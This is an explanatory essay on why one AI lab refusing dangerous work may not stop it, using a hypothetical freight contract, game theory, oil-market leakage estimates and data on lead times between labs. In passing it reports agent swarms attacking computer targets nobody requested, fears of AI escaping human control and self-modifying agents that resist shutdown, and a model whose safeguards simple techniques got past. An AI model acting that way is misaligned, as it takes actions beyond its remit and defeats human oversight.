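# Substitute suppliers and the difficulty of stopping dangerous AI development

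## Why stopping one supplier may not stop the activity

When one AI company refuses work that it considers dangerous, the customer can often pay another company to do it. "Pay-someone-else problem" is a descriptive label for this difficulty, not an established economics term. The difficulty matters because many plans for making AI safer depend on some company refusing such work.

In a hypothetical case, a freight company wants AI agents that can rewrite their own code and run its computer network around the clock without human approval. It offers $50 million to Alder, a leading AI developer. Alder's engineers doubt that anyone could shut the agents down once they were running, so Alder declines. Six weeks later Birch, a competitor whose models are about as good, takes the fee and builds the system.

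Alder's refusal raises three separate questions: whether Alder avoided complicity, whether the world is any safer, and what Alder lost by refusing. People who argue about refusals tend to treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

### Clean hands, safety and cost

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man, George, who can take a job making weapons of mass destruction. If George refuses, his family stays poor and someone who will do more harm takes the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams objected to treating George's acts and the other man's acts as interchangeable, when only the former are George's own. It adds that he did not argue that George must refuse. On Williams's view, Alder has a reason to care about not building the agents even if they will exist by spring anyway.

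Jonathan Glover defended the opposite view in 1975. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, he held that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference to the outcome. But he also thought that people are often misled about such cases, because an act can have further effects that nobody counted. Tony Blair used the argument in 2002, when he said that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would supply them. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* replies that even a theory that judges acts only by their consequences cannot justify this defence.

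Onlookers may be more forgiving than either philosopher. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) proposes a psychological model in which people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. If the model is right, Birch would attract less blame in a market with a dozen willing labs than in one with two, and public shame might be less of a deterrent.

If Birch builds the same system to the same standard, the refusal only delays it by six weeks, and if Birch builds it less carefully, the refusal leaves the world less safe. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, described this worry in Time in 2023, writing that if a careful lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up in charge. But other suppliers may not replace all of the withdrawn work. The careers adviser Benjamin Todd once emphasized the idea that someone else will do the job you turn down,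 but later gave it less weight. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), he observed that when a person turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because no suitable substitute exists. Frontier AI is skilled work with few suppliers, so leakage, the share of a withdrawn activity that other suppliers restore, could be well below 100%.

Alder gives up $50 million by refusing the work, whether or not Birch exists. Its refusal prevents the dangerous system only if Birch isn't there to build it. Otherwise, the refusal delays the system, and the fee goes to Birch. Real companies report similar sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead.

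### What people fear, and who disagrees

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had named the main dangers: AI systems could escape human control, criminals or terrorists could use them to break into computers or make biological weapons, and AI could severely disrupt the economy. He cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about a more capable swarm with the same faults. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, emphasized AI that automates AI research, which could push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

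People disagree about how dangerous AI is. When Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from high-level machine intelligence. Some people expect AI to be a normal technology, about as transformative as electricity or the car. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser told the labs in September 2026 that they are free to stop if they believe their products are dangerous. But one lab stopping would end the activity only if no substitute supplier, such as Birch, continued it.

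### The actors and what they want

Alder and Birch stand in for frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies want revenue and a leading position, but many of their leaders also believe that the technology will turn out better if they build it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf takes a less charitable view in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which describes a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash and notes that Anthropic was winning.

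Investors want a return, and if one lab disappoints them, they can invest in another. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading toward potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI had postponed its offering beyond that year. Staff have mixed motives. Grace mentions researchers chasing fame and fortune, yet the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing the whole field. Scarce researchers also have a power that investors lack, since a lab cannot easily run without them.

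Labs depend on firms that supply computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines a lab's compute as the chips, data centers and electricity it uses, and treats compute as a frontier lab's main input. Chip makers such as Nvidia want to sell their chips, and cloud companies want to keep their machines rented. If Alder cancels an order, Birch may want the capacity. Customers like the freight company mostly want the job done at an acceptable price, and may not care much whose model does it.

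National governments want growth and military strength, and they fear falling behind. The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* describes AI as the technology that will shape growth, military strength and competitiveness for decades. Huamani and Chan list the administration's wish to keep an edge over China among the obstacles to a slowdown. States and cities have their own aims. A US state may want to protect its residents from a product and also want the jobs that a data center brings. It may lose the power to choose, because the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, proposed by the White House (2026), would override state AI laws, though it had not become law by July 2026.

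### Why a company is not like a government

A lasting agreement to hold back is hard to secure because companies are impermanent. Customers can switch to a competitor, and owners can sell a company, move it to another country, or change its purpose. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then became a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, and later a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes these changes to pressure to raise capital for computing.

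People can also leave one company and start again at another. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much newer company. If OpenAI had promised in its first year never to build a certain kind of system, that promise would not ordinarily have bound Thinking Machines.

A national government cannot relocate, and no rival can take over its functions by offering a lower price. Its promises usually outlast the ministers who made them, although governments do leave treaties. Its most useful power here is that it can command every company inside its borders, including those not yet founded. But it cannot command suppliers abroad, so if one country forbids the freight company's agents, a data center in another may be able to run them.

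### Why carrying on can look sensible to each

Birch could make this choice without malice or stupidity. Suppose the agents have a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is then $100 million, twice the $50 million fee. Suppose also that Birch would pay for only a fifth of any damage, because the victims are scattered and liability is hard to prove. Birch's own expected loss is then $20 million, so it expects to gain $30 million from the contract before building costs. The other $80 million of expected damage falls on people who had no part in the contract. Economists call such a cost an externality. Gan applies the idea to speed, arguing that each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

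A second model, the prisoner's dilemma, covers two labs choosing at the same time. Each lab does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the example below, the payoffs for Alder and Birch are invented, higher numbers are better, and Alder's payoff comes first.

| | Birch slows | Birch speeds up |
|---|---|---|
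| Alder slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder speeds up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch slows, Alder gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by slowing. If Birch speeds up, Alder gets 2 by speeding up and 1 by slowing. So Alder speeds up either way. Birch does the same, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that AI labs plausibly face the same incentives. A lab that speeds up while others slow may capture the market, and a lab that slows while others speed up may lose its place for good.

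It is debatable whether AI development really has these payoffs. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprinting could drown everyone, including themselves. Lowering each 4 in the table to a 2 represents this danger to a lab that speeds up alone. Alder then does better to slow down if Birch does, but still does better to speed up if Birch speeds up. The same holds for Birch, so slowing together can last if each lab trusts the other to do it. Much of the disagreement over whether labs could ever hold back is about the payoff for speeding up alone.

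In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) also points out that the players can talk to each other. Grace asks what exactly stops four very capable people, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, from agreeing on a mutual pause and then persuading the others they need, including China's leader. The question is fair, and "game theory" is not a sufficient answer.

An agreement of that kind would be joint restraint, in which several competitors slow or stop together. Alder's refusal was unilateral restraint, in which one actor stopped while the others remained free to continue. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that acting alone is difficult because each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead. Amodei's September plan included both kinds of restraint. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but the plan left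 limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies, with government support, and then among governments.

### Pledges, contracts, laws and treaties

Restraint also depends on what happens to someone who breaks a promise, and no court enforces a pledge. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed one such pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing themselves to safety controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules; Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally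 binding". Gan adds that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the labs develop AI.

A court will enforce a contract only between the parties who made it. An investor's contract with Alder could bar it from ever building agents that rewrite their own code, but Birch could go on building them because it did not sign the contract.

A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state can punish those who break it. Freese (2026) therefore argues in *Competition Is Not an Excuse* that if a responsible company suffers because its competitors are allowed to behave irresponsibly, "somebody else will do it" is a reason for common rules, not against them. This argument works within one country. Across borders, it requires a treaty, a binding agreement between national governments, which usually binds a company only after its own government has turned the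 terms into domestic law. Alder and Birch cannot sign a treaty, and neither, in general, can a city or a US state.

### Filling the gap and hurrying to keep up

Two mechanisms can defeat Alder's restraint, and the phrase "if we don't, someone else will" covers both. In the substitution problem, Birch supplies the freight company with the agents that Alder does not, and Alder need not change its own behaviour. In the race problem, Birch's progress makes Alder hurry. Alder might cut short its safety testing because Birch is about to release a stronger model, even if no customer has switched.

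Substitution between suppliers and a race between them can each occur without the other. Many firms can supply ordinary web hosting, so a customer turned away by one host can find another the same day, even though the hosts are not in a race. Two labs might hold long contracts with separate customers, so that neither could take over the other's work, and still race because the first to reach some capability would gain a lasting advantage.

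In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander argues that nobody won the electricity race in a way that mattered for long, and that outside the most extreme scenarios, a follower two years behind would have only slightly worse AI. He reserves the word "race" for a case where AI improves itself very rapidly after crossing some threshold. If Alexander is right, labs have less reason to hurry. But a follower with only slightly worse models can supply customers the leader refuses, so the same small gap makes substitution easier. If one lab is years ahead in a way that matters, the customers it refuses will struggle to find a substitute, but other labs will have an enormous incentive to catch up.

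The two problems can also make each other worse through money. Birch can spend the freight company's $50 million on chips and researchers to finish its next model sooner. That gives Alder a reason to hurry that it did not have before it refused.

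## How much of a refused activity others take over

Oil economists have spent years studying a problem similar to the pay-someone-else problem. When one company leaves its oil in the ground, other producers pump more, and the climate benefits only from the part they do not replace. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives that part from two numbers. The derivation works for any market in which many suppliers compete for buyers, so it also helps estimate what a refusal like Alder's achieves.

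### How the price divides the gap

Suppose customers buy 1,000 systems like the freight company's each year from many suppliers, and Alder, which used to build ten of them, stops. At the old price, buyers now want ten more systems than suppliers offer, so they bid the price up. The higher price leads some suppliers to build more and some buyers to go without. The price settles when the extra systems built and the purchases dropped add up to ten.

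How the gap divides depends on how strongly each side reacts to price. The supply elasticity, e_s, is the percentage by which the other suppliers expand when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, e_d, is the percentage by which buyers cut back. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here.) If the price rises by x percent, suppliers add e_s × x percent and buyers drop e_d × x percent. Together these must match m, the percentage of the market that Alder withdrew:

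(e_s + e_d) × x = m, so x = m / (e_s + e_d)

Buyers who give up account for e_d × x. Dividing that by m gives the share of the withdrawn activity that truly disappears:

share that disappears = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

Leakage is the rest, e_s / (e_d + e_s).

If e_d is 0.5 and e_s is 2, Alder's withdrawal of 1% of the market raises the price by 1% / 2.5, or 0.4%. Other suppliers expand by 0.8%, which is eight systems, and buyers give up 0.2%, which is two. Four fifths of what Alder withdrew therefore leaks to other suppliers, and one fifth disappears. Because m cancels out, the split would be the same if Alder had built one system or twenty, so a small supplier prevents little only because it had little to withdraw.

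For a single contract, the freight company either finds Birch or it doesn't, so the formula's four fifths is the average leakage over many such refusals.

Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price entirely or if other suppliers will provide any amount at the old price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. Leakage can come closer to 100% for AI services. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a new supplier needs little more than suitable computers. While some of those computers are idle, serving one more customer barely raises the price. Buyers also have many developers to choose from. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Nearly complete leakage is a reasonable guess for work that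 dozens of models can do, but not for work that only two or three can do.

### Full data centers, worse substitutes and large refusers

Other suppliers whose data centers are full can't expand much, however high the price goes. If e_s is 0.25, two thirds of the withdrawn activity disappears, compared with a fifth if e_s is 2. But the shortage lasts only until someone opens new capacity. Prest and colleagues note that elasticities are small over a few months, often close to zero, but can be much larger in the long run. If suppliers need longer to build data centers than buyers need to change their plans, a refusal will look more effective in its first months than it turns out to be.

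Full data centers also limit the total amount of AI work, but not necessarily the dangerous part. The freight company could outbid a customer with a harmless job, and Birch would then build the agents and turn that customer away. Total AI work would fall by as much as the formula predicts, but the work Alder objected to would go ahead in full.

Birch's version may also be more or less harmful than Alder's. Prest and colleagues account for this kind of difference by multiplying the leaked quantity by the pollution that each replacement barrel causes. Similarly, if a system from Alder would cause expected harm h_A and one from Birch would cause h_B, a refusal by Alder lowers total harm only when leakage × h_B is less than h_A. At 80% leakage, refusing reduces harm if Birch's systems are less than 1.25 times as dangerous as Alder's, and increases it if they are more dangerous than that. At 50%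 leakage, refusing increases harm only if Birch's systems are more than twice as dangerous. The familiar worry that refusing lets a reckless competitor take over is therefore correct in some cases, depending on the leakage rate and the relative danger of the two developers' systems, which people rarely estimate.

A substitute may also be worse at the job, and some buyers won't pay for it. For routine work, the difference hardly matters. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are capable enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. But a lab has most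 reason to refuse work that needs the strongest models, and a buyer who uses a weaker model for that work may not get a working system.

Others also replace less of the refused activity when the refuser is a large supplier, because they expand from a smaller base. If the refuser had a share s of the market, and supply and demand are linear, the fraction of the refused activity that disappears is e_d / (e_d + (1 − s) × e_s). With the earlier elasticities and a refuser that supplied half the market, a third disappears instead of a fifth. CEPR's *The Impact of OPEC on Climate Change* applies the same reasoning to the oil cartel OPEC, whose cuts raise the price and so draw in producers outside the cartel.

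This kind of leakage works entirely through the price, so cutting demand along with supply could prevent it. If buyers withdraw ten orders when Alder withdraws ten systems, the price doesn't change and Birch has no new reason to expand. Resources' *Partners, Not Rivals* applies this reasoning to oil and argues that governments should cut supply and demand in parallel.

### Oil left in the ground

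Leakage can't be observed directly. If a company shuts a well in New Mexico and a producer somewhere else pumps an extra half barrel in response, no record connects the two. Prest and colleagues therefore collected published estimates of elasticities, 21 for demand, which average 0.33, and nine for supply, which average 0.42. With these averages, the formula gives leakage of 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. To allow for uncertainty, they also drew 10,000 random pairs from the published estimates and found average leakage of 57%.

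They then combined leakage with emissions data for 586 oil and gas fields. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions over its life cycle, and an average barrel about 520. Leaving the Canadian barrel in the ground saves about 350 kilograms if average oil partly replaces it, and about 280 if oil from other oil sands does. Net emissions fell in nearly 99% of 1.53 million simulations of different fields and substitutes.

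*Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, by Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, uses company-level data to estimate how oil firms responded to 84 reforms of production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Higher taxes mainly reduced exploration and new discoveries. The researchers used these estimates in a model of the oil market to simulate a royalty increase of 20 percentage points only in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the model, producers elsewhere offset 47–73% of the emission cuts in the medium term.

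Two quite different methods put oil leakage at somewhere between half and three quarters, though both rely on a market model for the last step. The figure doesn't transfer to AI, because oil has a world price and decades of data, and its producers face geological limits that software companies do not. But even though one barrel of crude is a fairly good substitute for another, a large part of what one producer withholds is not replaced by other producers. A claim that leakage in frontier AI is total therefore needs to be backed by an explanation of why it should be so much higher than in oil.

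### How much time a halt can buy

A leading lab may refuse to build something that nobody else can build yet. Leakage is then zero at first but may be complete later, so the useful measure is how long the refusal delays the technology.

If Alder leads Birch by g months and halts for L months, Alder reaches its next capability L months later than it would have without the halt. Birch, if it keeps its pace, reaches that capability g months after Alder's original date. The world has the capability as soon as either company does, so the halt delays it by the smaller of L and g.

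If Alder leads Birch by five months and halts for two, the delay is two months and Alder resumes three months ahead. If Alder halts for twelve months, Birch catches up after five, so the delay is only five months and Alder resumes seven months behind. Halting beyond the fifth month puts Alder further behind without adding to the delay.

If Birch also halts, g becomes their lead over the next company. A lab's lead over its closest competitor limits what it can do alone. If all the American labs act together, the limit is their lead over everyone else.

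### How large the leads are

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst, separates two things that people call the gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The delay depends on the forward-looking gap, but most published figures are backward-looking, since computing them requires no forecast.

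A follower that improves more slowly than the leader will need more time to reach the leader's current level than the number of months it is behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight models 8 points behind the best closed ones on its capability index. The closed models had gained those 8 points in about four months. At the 16 points a year that scaling01 estimates for Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, the same gain would take six months.

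Most of the measurements in the table below use a method from research on school exams. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks to estimate the ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) later assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The estimates for computer hacking come from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and from Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. All the gaps are backward-looking.

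| Follower | Ahead of it | Ability | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | Closed models | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US models | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | US models | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | US models | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2 | Closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
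| GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that were not public and found a lag of eight months. On a private test of moving software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. Developers can train toward public tests, so the eight-month figure is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual task would find.

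The lead also depends on the ability in question. According to Axios, Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks. This did not refute Amodei's estimate, because K3 was well behind in tests of cyber capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never took full control of the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models got to step 28.5.

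It's hard to see a trend. AISI's gap for hacking was six to ten months in earlier evaluations and had since narrowed. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, so the four-month gap in May 2026 was, if anything, slightly wider.

The leads between the top American labs are much shorter. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 in March, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. These differences are well inside the margins of error. But Anthropic also announced a stronger model that April, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave only selected users access. scaling01 estimates its score at 161, above anything the other labs had released. Public rankings can therefore miss a lab's strongest model, and scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back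 their best ones. On the public evidence, a top lab that stopped alone in the spring of 2026 would have delayed general progress by perhaps two months, if at all. If the top American labs had stopped together, they might have delayed it by half a year or more.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than six months later Zhipu had released a model with strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Barry's gap of six to seven months fits their account. Anthropic did not halt development, so the episode shows only how quickly a competitor follows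 a leader that keeps going.

### Do followers need the leader?

The delay bound assumes that Birch keeps its pace after Alder stops. If Birch moves at k times its old pace, closing a lead of g months takes g / k months. A six-month lead takes eight months to close if Birch slows to three quarters of its old pace, and four months if it speeds up by half. Rivals may change speed deliberately, but there are reasons to expect k to change even if they don't.

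Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. One reason followers keep up is that ideas spread, and a developer that knows an approach works can skip much of the exploration needed to find it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs followed within months, some using several times less compute.

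Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its own R1, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1 itself. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. It estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of data, and says that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

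Sources disagree about how much copying from American models has helped Chinese labs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of such copying, and scaling01 thinks it explains at least some of their gains. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that it contributed little to K3, and credits Moonshot with good execution on data, algorithms and training environments.

The dispute matters less for the delay than it first seems to. If Alder halts, its published papers, the models it already sells and the knowledge that they are possible all remain available. Birch can use these to reach Alder's current level, so the bound should hold roughly until then. If Alder has kept its best model private, however, Birch can't learn from that model's outputs, though it may still know that such a model is possible. Alder's absence would matter more once Birch had caught up. Epoch AI points out that copying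 and distillation only help a company to catch up, and that getting ahead requires new ideas. Many of the most important ones, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. If both stopped, progress might well slow once the followers had caught up, and the total delay would then exceed the lead.

Better algorithms help everyone who learns about them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so developers could get the same result a year later with a sixth of the compute. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about fifteen months without adding any. The actual gaps are shorter, partly because the followers have also been adding compute. The fifteen-month estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful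 if the labs that produce many of the improvements have stopped.

A lack of compute may hold followers back more than a lack of ideas. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. In its April essay, Epoch judged that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making enough chips in China. That difficulty may also make chips a useful point of control. A follower with barely enough compute to match Alder's current model might need much longer to surpass it.

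Staff moves could have the opposite effect. A researcher who joined Alder to build frontier models may leave for Birch rather than wait out a twelve-month halt, and would know which of Alder's experiments failed. Epoch AI notes that researchers already move in both directions between richer and poorer labs, including from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. Pay limits the flow to China, because early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But another rich American lab could match Alder's salaries. A halt by one lab would therefore probably release more know-how to its close competitors, which determine how long the delay lasts, than to distant ones.

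### The argument that refusing makes no difference

In the best-known example from Glover's 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a hundred armed bandits steal the lunches of a hundred villagers, one each. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. Now no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny harm as a fraction of the whole harm rather than as nothing.

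In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit built on the example to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together hurt people. This helps against the claim that one engineer or one contract is too small to matter, but it helps less when someone else fully replaces whoever refuses. If Birch builds exactly the agents that Alder would have built, on the same day, Alder's refusal doesn't make even a small difference to the outcome. Williams's point about George, which is not about outcomes, still stands.

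The argument that someone else would do the work anyway often comes up when people discuss jobs at AI labs. Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety researchers should stay away from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because their work makes the companies' products easier to sell and their reputations easier to defend. A commenter answered that someone less qualified and less motivated by safety would take the job. The commenter applied this even to jobs that make AI more capable, saying that another engineer would do the work about as well but without the concern for safety.

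That reply works only if two assumptions both hold. The replacement must be nearly as good at making AI more powerful, because otherwise the refusal would slow the lab down. The replacement must also care noticeably less about safety, in a role where caring affects what the lab does. Both could be true of a junior programming post with hundreds of applicants. The first is doubtful for scarce specialists because, as Todd observed, skilled posts often stay empty. Even when the lab does find someone, that person has usually left another job, so the shortage moves to their previous employer. Whether that's an improvement depends on the work they were doing there.

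When others do only part of the work Alder refused, or do it late, the refusal changes the outcome in ways the no-difference argument leaves out. Delay can be valuable if somebody uses it. Fasano and colleagues report that while few people had access to Mythos Preview, defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A six-week delay is worth much less if nobody uses it to prepare for the freight company's agents.

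A refusal can also leave the buyer with a weaker product or a higher price. If Birch knows that Alder has said no, it may ask $60 million where Alder would have charged $50 million, and a less determined customer would drop the project. But a customer who stays pays Birch $10 million more. A weaker product reduces the danger if it's less capable of doing harm, but adds to it if the product is weak because Birch skipped the safety testing.

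The effect of a refusal can also depend on a threshold. Suppose that a dangerous project needs 20 specialists of a rare kind and can't start with 19. One refusal stops the project if the lab has exactly 20 willing candidates, but changes nothing if it has 30. A specialist who doesn't know the number should weigh the small chance that refusing will stop the whole project. That chance may matter a good deal when specialists are few, but it's negligible when the lab has hundreds to choose from. Thresholds can also work against the refuser, because the customers Alder turns away might be just enough to persuade Birch to open a department for them.

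A refusal can also set an example. Another person asked Ellen why it would be worse for these jobs to go to people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as it can, than to anyone else. Ellen answered that looking at one person's decision in isolation is too narrow, because if a whole community stopped recommending these jobs, its members and the public would see the labs differently. In leakage terms, a refusal that persuades other suppliers to refuse lowers e_s. A refusal can't do this if nobody hears about it, which is a reason for people who quit on principle to say so. But a respected engineer who could persuade more colleagues from inside may have a reason to stay. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization whose job listings Ellen criticized, defended them by saying that working in a lab can be the best step for some of its readers.

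Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who think about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as irresistible and any delay short of forever as worthless. Her counterexamples are technologies that had obvious value but that people pursued slowly or hardly at all. Researchers halted early work on recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for it. Few people in any country have pursued human cloning, even though the countries have no formal agreement on it. Penicillin was delayed without anyone objecting to it. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

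These cases are good evidence that developing a technology is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that refusal alone can prevent it. In several of them, the law was responsible for much of the restraint. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, for about three decades, and Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. A scientist tempted to replace a colleague who had refused would have had to consider the law as well as the pay.

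## Cases in which a buyer turned to another AI supplier

The best-documented refusals by AI suppliers all involve armed forces or intelligence services. Reporters cover these buyers closely, but the buyers keep secrets, so the public often learns that a supplier has changed without learning what the new one does.

### Google and Project Maven

The US Department of Defense wanted computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images, for Project Maven, and Google had a contract to help. According to NeuronFeed, Google withdrew in 2018 after about 4,000 employees signed a petition objecting to the work.

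Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, continued the work on Maven. Its Maven Smart System gathers battlefield data and identifies targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon reportedly made it a "program of record", a status that makes the system easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Startmag, citing Reuters, reported that Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

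It's hard to tell whether Google's departure delayed the program, or for how long. Palantir's system does much more than recognize objects in images, so its success is poor evidence of how quickly anyone replaced Google's contribution. It is also unclear whether Palantir accepted any limits that Google had not. But the employees had objected to the work itself, not to its terms, and eight years later the program was still growing.

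By leaving, Google lost a place in that market, and it spent the following years cautiously rebuilding its government business. In April 2026 the company that had once refused became a substitute supplier itself, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that more than 600 employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai not to sign. Fortune (2026) pointed out in May that Google could now argue, as it couldn't in the Maven dispute, that it was not alone, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms.

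### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, wanted somewhere to store and analyze intercepted phone calls. According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank and ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian and two partner publications exposed it on August 6, 2025.

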